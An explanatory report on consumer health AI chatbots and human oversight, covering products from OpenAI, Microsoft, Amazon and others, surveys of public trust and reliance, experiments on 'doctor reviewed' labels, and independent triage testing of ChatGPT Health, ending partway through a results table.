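# Trust and human oversight in consumer health AI

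## What consumer health AI does and what human oversight means

Consumer health AI is AI that the public uses directly, without going through a clinic, for questions about symptoms, test results or treatment. Most of these products are chatbots that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each released one in January 2026, and Microsoft followed in March. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) adds Verily Me, which Alphabet's health subsidiary Verily launched in late 2025. Human oversight means any arrangement in which a named person can check, change or stop what the AI tells a user or does for them. Companies describe very different arrangements in similar, reassuring words, and the differences become clear when a single test result passes through several of these services.

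### One blood result, three kinds of service

Suppose a woman opens her patient portal before her doctor has commented on her results and finds a potassium level of 5.6 millimoles per litre, marked "high". The lab's normal range stops at about 5, and the flag is based only on that range, without regard to her circumstances. A reading of 5.6 can be caused by blood cells that burst in the sample tube, a common type of blood pressure tablet, or failing kidneys. At higher levels, potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.

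She might begin with a chatbot that explains the result. ChatGPT can tell her what potassium does in the body, ask which medicines she takes, compare the figure with earlier tests if she has connected her records, and draft questions for her doctor. OpenAI opened a dedicated version, ChatGPT Health, to a small group of early users on 7 January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes human involvement before the conversation takes place. Over two years, more than 260 physicians gave feedback on model outputs some 600,000 times, and physicians wrote the marking criteria for HealthBench, the company's test of health answers. The company doesn't describe any clinician reading an individual user's chat. It says the product is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat, and leaves medical decisions to the user and her doctor.

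OpenAI has since rebuilt the product. The January version kept health chats in a separate space, and the company promised that health information would never flow back into ordinary chats. But according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside that space. A member of the product team told reporters that the arrangement "really wasn't working" (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available*). So when OpenAI began opening the feature to adults across the US on 23 July, it let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, by default only after the user gave permission. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting instead. The default is "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and a user who wants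 to approve each use has to choose "Always ask".

Other services explain the result and then steer the user towards care. With Copilot Health, which Microsoft announced on 12 March 2026, the woman could search for a clinician by specialty, location, insurance, language or gender, and then decide whether to book. Athni classes Copilot Health as care navigation because it offers this search. The clinician is not part of the product. In *Introducing Copilot Health*, Microsoft presents the doctor's role as the appointment, and says users will arrive better prepared. *About Copilot Health* adds that the tool is no substitute for professional advice. Microsoft ran a waitlist at launch, and a preview is now open to US adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium.

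Amazon's Health AI goes further, because Amazon also owns the clinic it connects users to. The company launched it for members of One Medical, its primary care business. It extended the service to the Amazon website and shopping app on 10 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's Health AI agent is now on its website and app* (2026). Amazon says Health AI can explain a lab result, book an appointment and connect the user to a One Medical clinician by message, on video or in person. It sends requests for prescription renewals to a One Medical provider. In Amazon's first announcement, One Medical's chief medical officer called the relationship between patient and clinician "irreplaceable". In September, the booking company Zocdoc also made its providers bookable from inside Health AI, as Pennic (2026) reported in *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable*.

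Now suppose the woman's blood pressure tablets, which may have caused her high potassium, are running out. Doctronic's chatbot, which renews existing prescriptions under a state pilot in Utah, would ask her about side effects and changes in her health, then recommend or withhold a renewal. A doctor must approve each recommended renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. In October a doctor still had to approve renewals, and the system could not start a new treatment or change a dose, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Origo.

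Verily Me also involves clinicians, as licensed providers review users' records and send recommendations. Investment is moving toward services like this, though some of the people behind it want clinicians to do less over time. Oura, which makes smart rings, announced in November that it would buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company. In *AI is coming for primary care*, Pifer Parduhn (2026) quotes a wearables executive on the prospect of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors".

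### How a language model produces an answer

Engineers train a large language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of numerical weights until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text from the fragments before it. They then tune it on examples of good answers and ratings of answer quality. To answer a question, the model processes the whole conversation so far, computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 rounds.

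No step in that loop checks whether the finished sentence is true. When the training text covers a subject often and consistently, as it does the role of potassium in the body, the likely continuation is usually true. For an unusual combination of drugs and conditions it may be false, but it reads just as fluently, without the hesitation that would show a person was unsure. Digital Trends notes in *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* that general-purpose chatbots tend to sound confident even when they are wrong. Developers add web search, cited sources and longer reasoning before the answer appears, and Microsoft has Copilot Health favour established health organisations. These measures help, but OpenAI still tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should verify important information. ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, ranked the misuse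 of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, Healthcare Dive reported.

Even a perfectly reasoned answer can be wrong if the model lacks a relevant fact. Apart from its training and anything it looks up, the model has only what the user types and the data she has connected. If the woman doesn't mention her tablets and no record lists them, the answer will omit one of the most likely explanations unless the chatbot prompts her for them. Connected records supply some of the missing facts but introduce errors of their own. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, and that ChatGPT receives only the wearable data that the maker's app shares. Copilot Health finds records through a network of more than 50,000 US provider organisations, though Microsoft says the network doesn't include every provider. The chatbot also lacks information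 a doctor would get from seeing her in person, such as whether she looks ill.

### Information, interpretation and clinical decision

The same chat can contain information, interpretation and clinical decisions, which carry quite different weight. Telling this woman that potassium helps nerves and muscles work and that the lab's range ends at about 5 is giving her information that holds for anyone. Telling her that the tablet probably explains her result of 5.6, because her kidney tests were normal in the spring, is interpretation. Telling her to repeat the test today, stop the tablet or go to an emergency department is a clinical decision, or becomes one as soon as she acts on it.

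Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, quoted in Health Populi (2026), consider explaining a lab value relatively low-risk and interpreting complex symptoms or managing chronic conditions more problematic. The companies draw their own line at diagnosis and treatment. Neither line holds very well in practice. One of Amazon's sample questions for customers is "Can you explain my recent cholesterol results and what they mean for me?", which requests both information and interpretation. Interpretation is the reason to connect a medical record. An answer such as "this can wait until your next appointment" sounds like mild reassurance, but it determines how soon the user gets care. Sorting these products by risk therefore requires looking at their outputs, because a product described as informational will also produce interpretations and advice about when to seek care.

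### Four jobs that go by the name of oversight

If the chatbot wrongly tells the woman that 5.6 is nothing to worry about, the role of the humans behind the service determines who could catch the error.

Some people write the rules, as OpenAI's physicians do when they draft marking criteria and Amazon's clinical team did when it tested Health AI on a wide range of synthetic conversations. Amazon says the system had to match or exceed clinicians on safety-critical decisions before deployment. This work affects every user at once and costs nothing extra per answer, but it protects the woman only if somebody anticipated a case like hers and the model behaves as it did in the test.

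Others approve individual outputs. In this review before release, a clinician reads a particular answer or prescription and decides whether to release it. Doctronic's doctors do this for prescription renewals, and One Medical's providers receive the renewal requests that Health AI passes on. The clinician has a chance to see the potassium result next to the drug list before anything takes effect, if the result is on the screen and the clinician is paying attention.

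Escalation, or handing a case to a human, depends on a trigger. Amazon says that Health AI directs customers to a human provider whenever it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation. But a wrong answer can come with no sign of uncertainty, and a user who has just been reassured has little reason to ask for a doctor. A clinician watching the conversation live can also trigger escalation. In a study by Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, physicians monitored patients' chats with AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, before their appointments. Digital Trends reported that the physicians never had to stop a chat under the study's safety rules, but they caught one hallucination (a plausible but made-up statement) and added missing clinical information in five interactions. The study, which 98 patients completed, required a physician to monitor every conversation.

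In auditing, a clinician reads all conversations, or a sample of them, after users have received their answers. This can fix the fault for the next person with high potassium, but it helps the current one only if the audit happens within hours. Amazon calls its software agents "auditors" when they review conversations in real time and can refer them to human providers for clinical review. Such software may well catch many problems, but it counts as human oversight only once a named person sees the case. A company's claim that doctors are involved therefore means little unless the company says which of the four jobs they do, and on what share of cases.

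### How many people use it, and why

Polls have found that between a fifth and a third of US adults use AI for health. The main polls come from KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation; Gallup, working with the nonprofit West Health; and the Pew Research Center (2026). KFF published a second poll in June (KFF, 2026), and Pew covered the subject again in its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

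| Pollster | When | Whom they asked | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 adults | Gets health information from AI chatbots at least sometimes | About 20% |
| Gallup with West Health | 27 October–22 December 2025 | More than 5,500 adults | Has used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 adults | Used AI for health information or advice in the past year | 32% |
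| KFF | Published 17 June 2026 | US adults | Uses AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 1,919 chatbot users, from 3,488 adults | Ever uses chatbots to help understand lab results | 39% of chatbot users |

Much of the difference between the survey figures comes from the questions asked. Pew's October figure, which The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) compares with the others, counts people by how often they use chatbots and excludes those who rarely do. KFF's 32% includes anyone who used AI at least once in a year for physical health (29%) or mental health (16%); SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) gives the dates and sample. The period covered by Gallup's figure is less clear. Gallup's headline says that people "have used" AI for health, but AP (2026)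 reported the same quarter of adults as users within the past 30 days, and the question printed by West Health (2026) begins with that period. If AP is right, the poll found more frequent use than a yearly figure of 25% would suggest. Survey dates also matter, since KFF's monthly share rose from about 17% to 29% in two years.

Pew's June percentages look larger because only chatbot users, who make up 51% of adults, answered those questions. Of these users, 50% use a chatbot to work out what is causing symptoms, 44% to get information about treatments, 42% to learn more about a diagnosis, 39% to ask about lab results and 29% to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider. Those who ask about lab results are about one in five US adults.

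Company figures measure something different. OpenAI reported 230 million people a week worldwide asking health and wellness questions in January and more than 300 million in July, based on its own analysis and its own definition of a health question. Microsoft counts queries instead of people, 50 million a day, according to Axios' *Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool* (2026).

Speed is the reason people give most often. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 71% of those who had used AI for health in the past month wanted quick answers, and more than half used it before or after a medical appointment. Cost and access are much less common reasons. EMARKETER's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist* reports that 27% did not want to pay for a visit, 14% could not pay and 16% could not get an appointment. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health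 Information* (2026), one user in five named affordability or access as a major reason. Like the woman with the potassium result, 28% told KFF they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider, according to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, cites a 2025 survey that found an average wait of 23.5 days for a non-urgent physical with a family doctor in US metropolitan areas.

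The volume and speed of answers make it hard to review each one. If each of OpenAI's 300 million weekly users asked one question and a clinician spent one minute on each reply, the reviews would take 5 million hours a week, or the full-time work of 125,000 clinicians. Amazon does employ clinicians, but Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* puts the potential audience for its free consultations at 200 million Prime members. Reviewing answers before release would also make users wait, and many people turned to the chatbot to avoid waiting. These are fair reasons for lighter oversight, especially of answers that contain only information. But the access figures also support closer oversight, because a user who could not get an appointment has no doctor to notice when the chatbot is wrong about her potassium.

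## What users say they trust and what they act on

A chatbot's wrong answer about potassium harms a user only if they act on it. Surveys rarely measure whether people act on such answers. Most ask how comfortable people feel about AI in medicine, which poorly predicts what they do when a chatbot tells them a test result can wait.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is the user's belief about how likely the chatbot is to be right, while reliance is acting on an answer without checking it anywhere else. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as far as its accuracy on the task warrants, and no further.

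Suppose a chatbot is right 98 times in 100 when it explains what a blood test measures, but only 80 times in 100 when it judges how soon an abnormal result needs attention. (These figures are invented.) The woman with the potassium result has high trust in the chatbot but low reliance on it. She thinks it is nearly always right, yet she rings her sister, a nurse, before doing anything. Her neighbour trusts it little and thinks it is wrong half the time, but he relies on it heavily because he can't get an appointment for three weeks. A third user has checked a few of its explanations, found them all correct, and now follows its advice on urgency as well. Her trust and reliance are both too high on urgency, where one answer in five is wrong.

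A well-calibrated user would accept the explanation and get a second opinion on the urgency. How far a user should rely on 80% accuracy also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. It may be good enough for deciding whether to cut down on bananas, but not for deciding whether to stay at home with failing kidneys. A company that only tried to raise trust would improve the neighbour's opinion of its product but make the third user's problem worse.

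### What people say they would accept

The most detailed figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, which uses the same June 2026 survey as Pew's figures on chatbot use. The 3,488 US adults surveyed came from a standing panel that Pasquini (2026) describes in *Methodology* as nationally representative and randomly selected. For each of eight tasks, respondents could say they were open to AI doing it alone, open to it if a human did a final review, or not open to it.

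| Task | AI on its own (%) | AI with a final human review (%) | Not open to AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation for patients | 26 | 52 | 12 |
| Booking appointments | 29 | 44 | 18 |
| Prescription refill orders | 17 | 53 | 21 |
| Note-taking at appointments | 13 | 56 | 23 |
| Analysis of scans | 6 | 60 | 26 |
| Explanation of lab results | 8 | 53 | 31 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | 47 | 41 |
| Insurance claim decisions | 5 | 38 | 46 |

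Fewer than a third of adults accept AI working alone on any given task, even booking an appointment. Final human review is the most popular answer for every task except insurance claims, where the largest group wants no AI.

People's comfort with AI in health care also seems to depend on whether a survey question mentions a doctor's oversight. In the same Pew survey, 60% said they would feel uncomfortable if their doctor used AI "for things like diagnoses and treatments", and 30% said they would feel comfortable. That question didn't mention a doctor's review. Where Pew did include review, in the table above, half of adults accepted AI in diagnosis. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reported on a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 adults with a margin of error of 1.7 points. In that survey, 56% of patients said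 they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a doctor could change or override them, and only 9% wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. The mention of a doctor's oversight probably explains much of the difference between 30% and 56%.

A promise that a doctor can override the AI is a fairly weak form of oversight, because the doctor need not have looked at the decision. A final review implies that someone looks every time. Gallup's respondents reported similar comfort with different levels of doctor involvement. For X-rays and MRI scans, 53% were comfortable with AI deciding subject to a doctor's override, and 52% with a doctor deciding with some help from AI. For medication, the figures were 49% and 45%. Without any doctor, comfort fell to 13% for scans and 11% for medication. People want a doctor involved, but a service can learn little from their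 answers about where in the process the doctor should be.

A separate Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians suggests that many underestimate their patients' openness, but it doesn't show by how much. In that survey, 36% thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions a doctor could override. The 20-point gap Thompson describes between patients and doctors compares the share of patients who are comfortable (56%) with the share of clinicians who think most of their patients would be. A clinician who guessed that 48% of patients would be comfortable would be only eight points too low, but would still not be counted in the 36%.

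Americans have not become more enthusiastic about health AI as its use has grown. In a January 2026 poll for Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center, 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024 (HealthDay, 2026). The share who believed AI could make healthcare more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. The poll had 1,007 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the ten-point drop in openness is probably real.

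Pew's longer series looks flatter. IT-Online's *Americans uncomfortable with AI in healthcare* (2023) reports that in Pew's earlier survey of 11,004 adults, 60% were uncomfortable and 39% comfortable with a provider relying on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. In 2026, 60% were again uncomfortable. The fall in comfort from 39% to 30% is harder to interpret, because Pew changed the wording slightly and 10% now answered "not sure", whereas the two earlier percentages already add up to 99%.

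Attitudes also vary by age and income. Among adults under 30, the share who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while people over 65 became more hopeful. In Pew Research Center's *Adults with more education and higher incomes are slightly more comfortable*, 43% of upper-income adults were comfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnoses and treatments, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. A service justified as a way to reach people who can't afford a doctor will therefore meet the most reluctance among those people.

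There is much broader agreement on disclosure. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of adults in the June survey consider it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI in their care. When Pew asked about particular tasks, 81% wanted to know if AI helped make a diagnosis, 80% if it explained lab results, 64% if it ordered refills and 56% if it scheduled an appointment. Only 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure whether one had. Of those who knew about it, 22% said they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

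### What people report doing

Low trust in AI health information doesn't stop people from acting on it. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, based on Gallup's earlier survey on health chatbots, found that only 4% of people who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy. Yet about 14 million US adults, roughly one in twenty, reported skipping a provider visit after using it.

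In Pew's June survey, only 8% of adults were open to AI explaining lab results on its own, but 20% already use chatbots to make sense of their lab results, according to Infobae's *En Estados Unidos, la IA ya entró al consultorio* (2026). So at least 12% of adults use a chatbot for a task they didn't say they were open to AI doing alone. Their answers may still be consistent, because Pew asked about AI at the doctor's office, and someone who types in a potassium result at home may think of her next appointment as the final review.

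TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026) cites a KFF survey in which 42% of people who consulted AI about their health did not follow up with a professional. Those who do follow up may not mention the chatbot's answer, and then the professional can't correct it. In data from Zocdoc, 39% of patients feared that their doctor would judge them for using AI.

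Estimates of how many people act on AI health advice without consulting a professional vary widely. TechTarget mentions an August 2026 survey of 1,250 insured adults in which 15% had acted on medical advice from AI without first consulting a doctor. In the Ohio State poll, 51% said they had used AI to make an important decision about their health care without consulting a professional. HealthDay presents this as a share of all adults, which is hard to reconcile with KFF's finding, a few weeks later, that only 32% had used AI for health at all in the past year. The Ohio State poll may have counted a wider range of tools or a longer period. Until someone explains the difference, 15% is the safer figure for planning.

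Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked it. The sample is too small for precise claims. Even if the 63 had been a random sample of chatbot users, which they weren't, the true share who followed the advice could be anywhere between about 36% and 60%, and the share who cross-checked it between about 11% and 30%.

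Yun and Bickmore describe the chatbot users as more cautious because they followed the advice less often than people follow advice from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. But they also checked it less often. People who neither follow an answer nor check it may have been curious or unconvinced, and they come to little harm. The risk is to people who follow an answer without checking it, and the published totals don't show how many did. Stated trust varied little between the sources, so it would not have predicted either difference.

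All these figures are self-reported, and they don't show whether people were right to rely on the chatbot. Someone who stays home because a chatbot correctly told her a bruise was harmless saves herself a fee and a doctor some time. The 14 million skipped visits may include many such cases, which is a fair argument for lighter oversight. They may also include people with a dangerous potassium level, and researchers can't distinguish the two groups from survey data that don't record what the chatbot told each person.

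### What changes when only the label changes

Experiments can show cause more clearly, because researchers can hold the advice fixed and change only what people believe about its origin. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two such experiments. The researchers wrote four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, with answers that ChatGPT drafted and a physician corrected. Everyone read the same text, but one group believed it came from a doctor, another from an AI chatbot, and a third from AI and a doctor together. The first study had 1,050 participants from about 60 countries, and the second had 1,230 people representative of the UK by age, gender and ethnicity.

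In both studies, people rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought only a doctor had written it. They found it equally easy to understand under all three labels. In the second study, they were also less willing to follow the advice if they believed AI was involved. The effects were small. In the first study, reliability ratings were 0.28 standard deviations higher under the doctor label than under the AI label. At that difference, a random reader from the doctor group would give a higher rating than a random reader from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

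Reis and colleagues also included one measure closer to behaviour. At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so under the doctor's label, 19% under the AI label and 23% under the joint label, and chance could explain the differences between the doctor's label and the other two. The bias against AI found in the ratings therefore did not appear when people had a chance to try the product. The researchers warn against reading a saved link as willingness to follow the advice.

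The second study probably makes labels look more powerful than they are in daily use, because the researchers excluded 137 people who could not correctly name the source of the advice at the end. That is sensible if the aim is to measure how a label affects people who notice it. But almost one recruit in ten missed or forgot a label that was central to the experiment, and more people would surely miss a small line of text under a chatbot's answer.

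*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied both who wrote the text and how it was labeled, so that some participants read human text under an AI label and the reverse. Participants gave higher trust scores to text written by a language model than to text written by human professionals. The label had a larger effect in the opposite direction, with text labeled "AI" averaging 3.82 out of 5 and text labeled "human professional" averaging 4.04.

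People also struggle to judge the accuracy of medical answers. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 participants to evaluate unlabeled answers from either doctors on an online health platform or a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'.

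Readers can judge whether advice fits what they already believe. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, randomly told 1,502 US adults that advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They also varied whether the advice, which was always accurate, matched common expectations. In the intuitive version of one case, the advice for a person with chest discomfort was to seek emergency care at once. In the counterintuitive version, the details made a heart attack unlikely and the advice was to manage acid reflux.

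The human nurse's advice scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13. Describing the AI as a healthcare specialist did not make its advice more credible overall. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, so the fit with expectations mattered about as much as the source. The gap between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was 0.48 points in a case about chest pain and 0.20 in one about diet and cholesterol. A user who feels well may therefore disbelieve a chatbot that correctly tells her that her potassium result is urgent, even though this is when relying on it would help her most.

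Distrust doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice, either. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment, physicians read chest X-rays alongside diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label. Even so, participants made significantly worse diagnoses when the advice was inaccurate, whatever its supposed source. A doctor's general scepticism about AI is therefore weak evidence that she will resist a particular wrong suggestion.

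### Whether a doctor's involvement raises trust

Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, summarized the Gallup results by writing that human oversight "sells" AI to patients. The surveys support this as a claim about what patients prefer, but the experiments support it only under some conditions and contradict it in one respect.

Reis and colleagues found contradictory evidence. Under their joint label, participants read that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented the chatbot's answer, which is close to what a service that reviews answers before release would tell users. Participants rated this advice no higher for reliability or empathy than advice from AI alone, and lower on both than advice from a doctor alone.

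Two US experiments found the opposite. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels varied in eight ways, including whether they included a statement that the patient's own provider had verified the results. When patients chose between two devices, that statement raised the probability that they would trust one by 15.5 percentage points and use it by 17.9 points. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to choose between imaginary clinic visits in which AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. They were 18.4 points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present.

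Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. Participants in the two American experiments compared options side by side, so they could see that one device or visit had a clinician and the other didn't. Each of Reis's participants saw only one label, which is closer to how people encounter a chatbot. But in a second experiment by Zhu and colleagues, patients rated labels one at a time, and information about oversight still raised their trust and their intention to use the device. Each patient rated four labels in a row, though, so they may still have compared them.

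The identity of the doctor may matter too. Zhu's label referred to the patient's own provider and Bracic's clinician was in the room, whereas Reis's doctor was an anonymous employee of a website. Reis and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted AI and humans together more once they were assured that the humans kept the final decision. Nobody has tested this directly, but if these explanations are right, Amazon's Health AI could gain trust by naming the One Medical doctor a user already sees, while a start-up might gain none from unnamed reviewers.

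People can also have less trust in a doctor who uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 adults rated physicians. They judged a physician less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if they read that the physician used AI, even for administration. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to between 3.15 and 3.32. Medical Economics (2026) describes an Annenberg survey in which 90% of respondents had confidence in their doctors, but nearly half weren't comfortable with a doctor using AI instead of independent judgement. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about summaries of clinical trials, patients trusted humans working alone the most and AI working alone the least. A doctor's involvement therefore often raises trust compared with AI alone, but people usually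 trust the combination less than a doctor alone.

Accuracy can matter more than a clinician's presence or FDA approval. Bracic and colleagues found that people were 32.5 points more likely to choose a visit when the AI outperformed a specialist than when it performed worse than a general practitioner. AI that matched a general practitioner gained 19.1 points over the same baseline, about as much as a clinician's presence added. FDA approval added 11.1 points. From the user's point of view, this is the best evidence for lighter oversight, because patients will accept proven performance in place of a clinician. The researchers add that requiring a clinician limits how far AI can extend care to places with too few clinicians. However, participants were told as fact how well the AI performed, which users of real chatbots cannot know, and their choices carried no risk.

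Almost all of this evidence is about preference. People said in surveys what they would accept, and in the choice experiments they chose between imaginary devices or visits. Among the experiments on users, only Reis's second study recorded an action, which was saving a link, and a doctor's involvement made no clear difference there.

### When the label earns more trust than the review

A line such as "reviewed by a doctor" can change how people feel about an answer without changing the answer. Zhu and colleagues varied the device's stated accuracy separately from its oversight, so the 15.5-point effect of oversight is separate from anything patients concluded from accuracy. Raising the accuracy from low to high had an effect of 16.6 points, so one statement about a provider's checks mattered nearly as much to these patients as a better device. Oversight was also one of the four kinds of information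 that reduced patients' doubts about the device, and a user with fewer doubts has less reason to check.

The statement about doctors had the most effect on people with little other information to judge by. It raised acceptance by 25.3 points among patients who were at most somewhat familiar with AI and by 9.6 points among those who knew it well. Among people aged 55 and over, the gain was 30.1 points, more than twice the gain in the younger groups. By contrast, accuracy figures had about twice as much effect on trust among patients with high reading health literacy as among those with low. Such a statement will therefore most influence older and less experienced users, who may be least able to find out what the doctors actually do.

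Whether this extra trust does harm depends on the detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches. Suppose 1,000 users each get an answer, 100 of the answers are wrong, and 60% of users act on their answer whether or not it is right. Without review, 60 people act on a wrong answer. Suppose doctors then review the answers, and a line telling users about the review raises the share who act to 75%, an increase similar in size to the one in Zhu's experiment. If the doctors catch half the errors, 50 wrong answers remain and about 38 people act on them, so the service is safer than it was without review. If they catch only 10%, 90 wrong answers remain and about 68 people act on them, so the service is more dangerous than it was without review.

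In general, write *r*₀ for the share of users who act on an answer without the line, *r*₁ for the share who act with it, and *d* for the detection rate. Fewer people act on wrong answers only if

(1 − *d*) × *r*₁ < *r*₀, or equivalently *d* > 1 − *r*₀/*r*₁.

If review raises the share of users who act on an answer from 60% to 75%, reviewers have to catch 20% of the errors to break even. This assumes that they correct what they catch, add no mistakes of their own, and that users act on right and wrong answers equally often. Shekar's results make the last assumption reasonable for people who can't judge accuracy. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of more people acting on good advice. Of the 900 answers that were already right, users would act on 675 instead of 540. If the errors are mild and the good advice is valuable, a service might accept a lower catch rate, but it probably shouldn't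 for urgent potassium results.

Users can't see the detection rate, *d*, so their trust in the line doesn't depend on it. A company whose doctors read every answer carefully and one whose doctors approve hundreds an hour could print the same words and gain the same trust. Neither has much competitive reason to spend more on the review unless someone publishes the detection rate.

No experiment described here put wrong advice under a "doctor reviewed" line and recorded whether people followed it. Such a trial would be fairly simple to run with paid volunteers and invented patients. Researchers would give everyone the same mix of right and wrong advice, show the line to a random half, and count separately how often each group followed the right advice and the wrong advice. The results for the wrong advice would give a service the *r*₀ and *r*₁ it needs to calculate the lowest detection rate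 at which it could honestly advertise its doctors.

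## Testing whether the advice is safe in users' hands

How much a reviewing doctor has to catch depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and what people do with its answers. A company can measure both before launch, but the cheapest tests leave out the user, and their results have poorly predicted how well people do when they use a chatbot.

### Four kinds of test

Testers can give exam questions to the model, give it vignettes (written patient cases with an agreed right answer), give the vignettes to people who then consult the model, or follow real users over time. Each method is more realistic and more expensive than the one before it.

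| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and benchmarks | Whether the model has the medical knowledge, and whether a new version has lost any | Whether it would get the facts it needs from a user |
| Vignettes put to the model | Which kinds of case it gets wrong, and in which direction | How users would describe the same case, and what they would do next |
| Vignettes put to people who use the model | Whether people decide better with the chatbot than without it | How they would behave when ill or frightened |
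| Follow-up of real users | Whether the service changes diagnoses, visits and harm | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

MedQA, the most widely used set of medical exam questions, comes from licensing exams. OpenAI's HealthBench scores written replies, including advice on when to seek emergency care. Both are useful for comparing one model version with the next. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) checked whether exam scores predict how people do with a chatbot's help. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their ten test scenarios, and the models mostly beat the 60% pass mark. In several cases, though, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that users will be safe,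 though a poor one is still a good reason to stop a launch.

HealthBench also comes from a company whose products it scores. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the chair of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School argues that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional".

### Sixty written cases put to ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely reported independent test that began two days after the product launched. The researchers wrote 30 patient scenarios across 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. Three physicians independently graded the urgency of the 60 versions and agreed closely.

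The researchers then made 16 variants of every vignette. They changed the patient's race and sex, added or left out a misleading remark (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and added or left out an obstacle such as lack of transport. They entered each variant in a new conversation, which gave 960 responses. Half the vignettes had a single right answer, and the main results come from those.

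| Right level of care | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% over-triaged |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% wrong |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% wrong |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% under-triaged |

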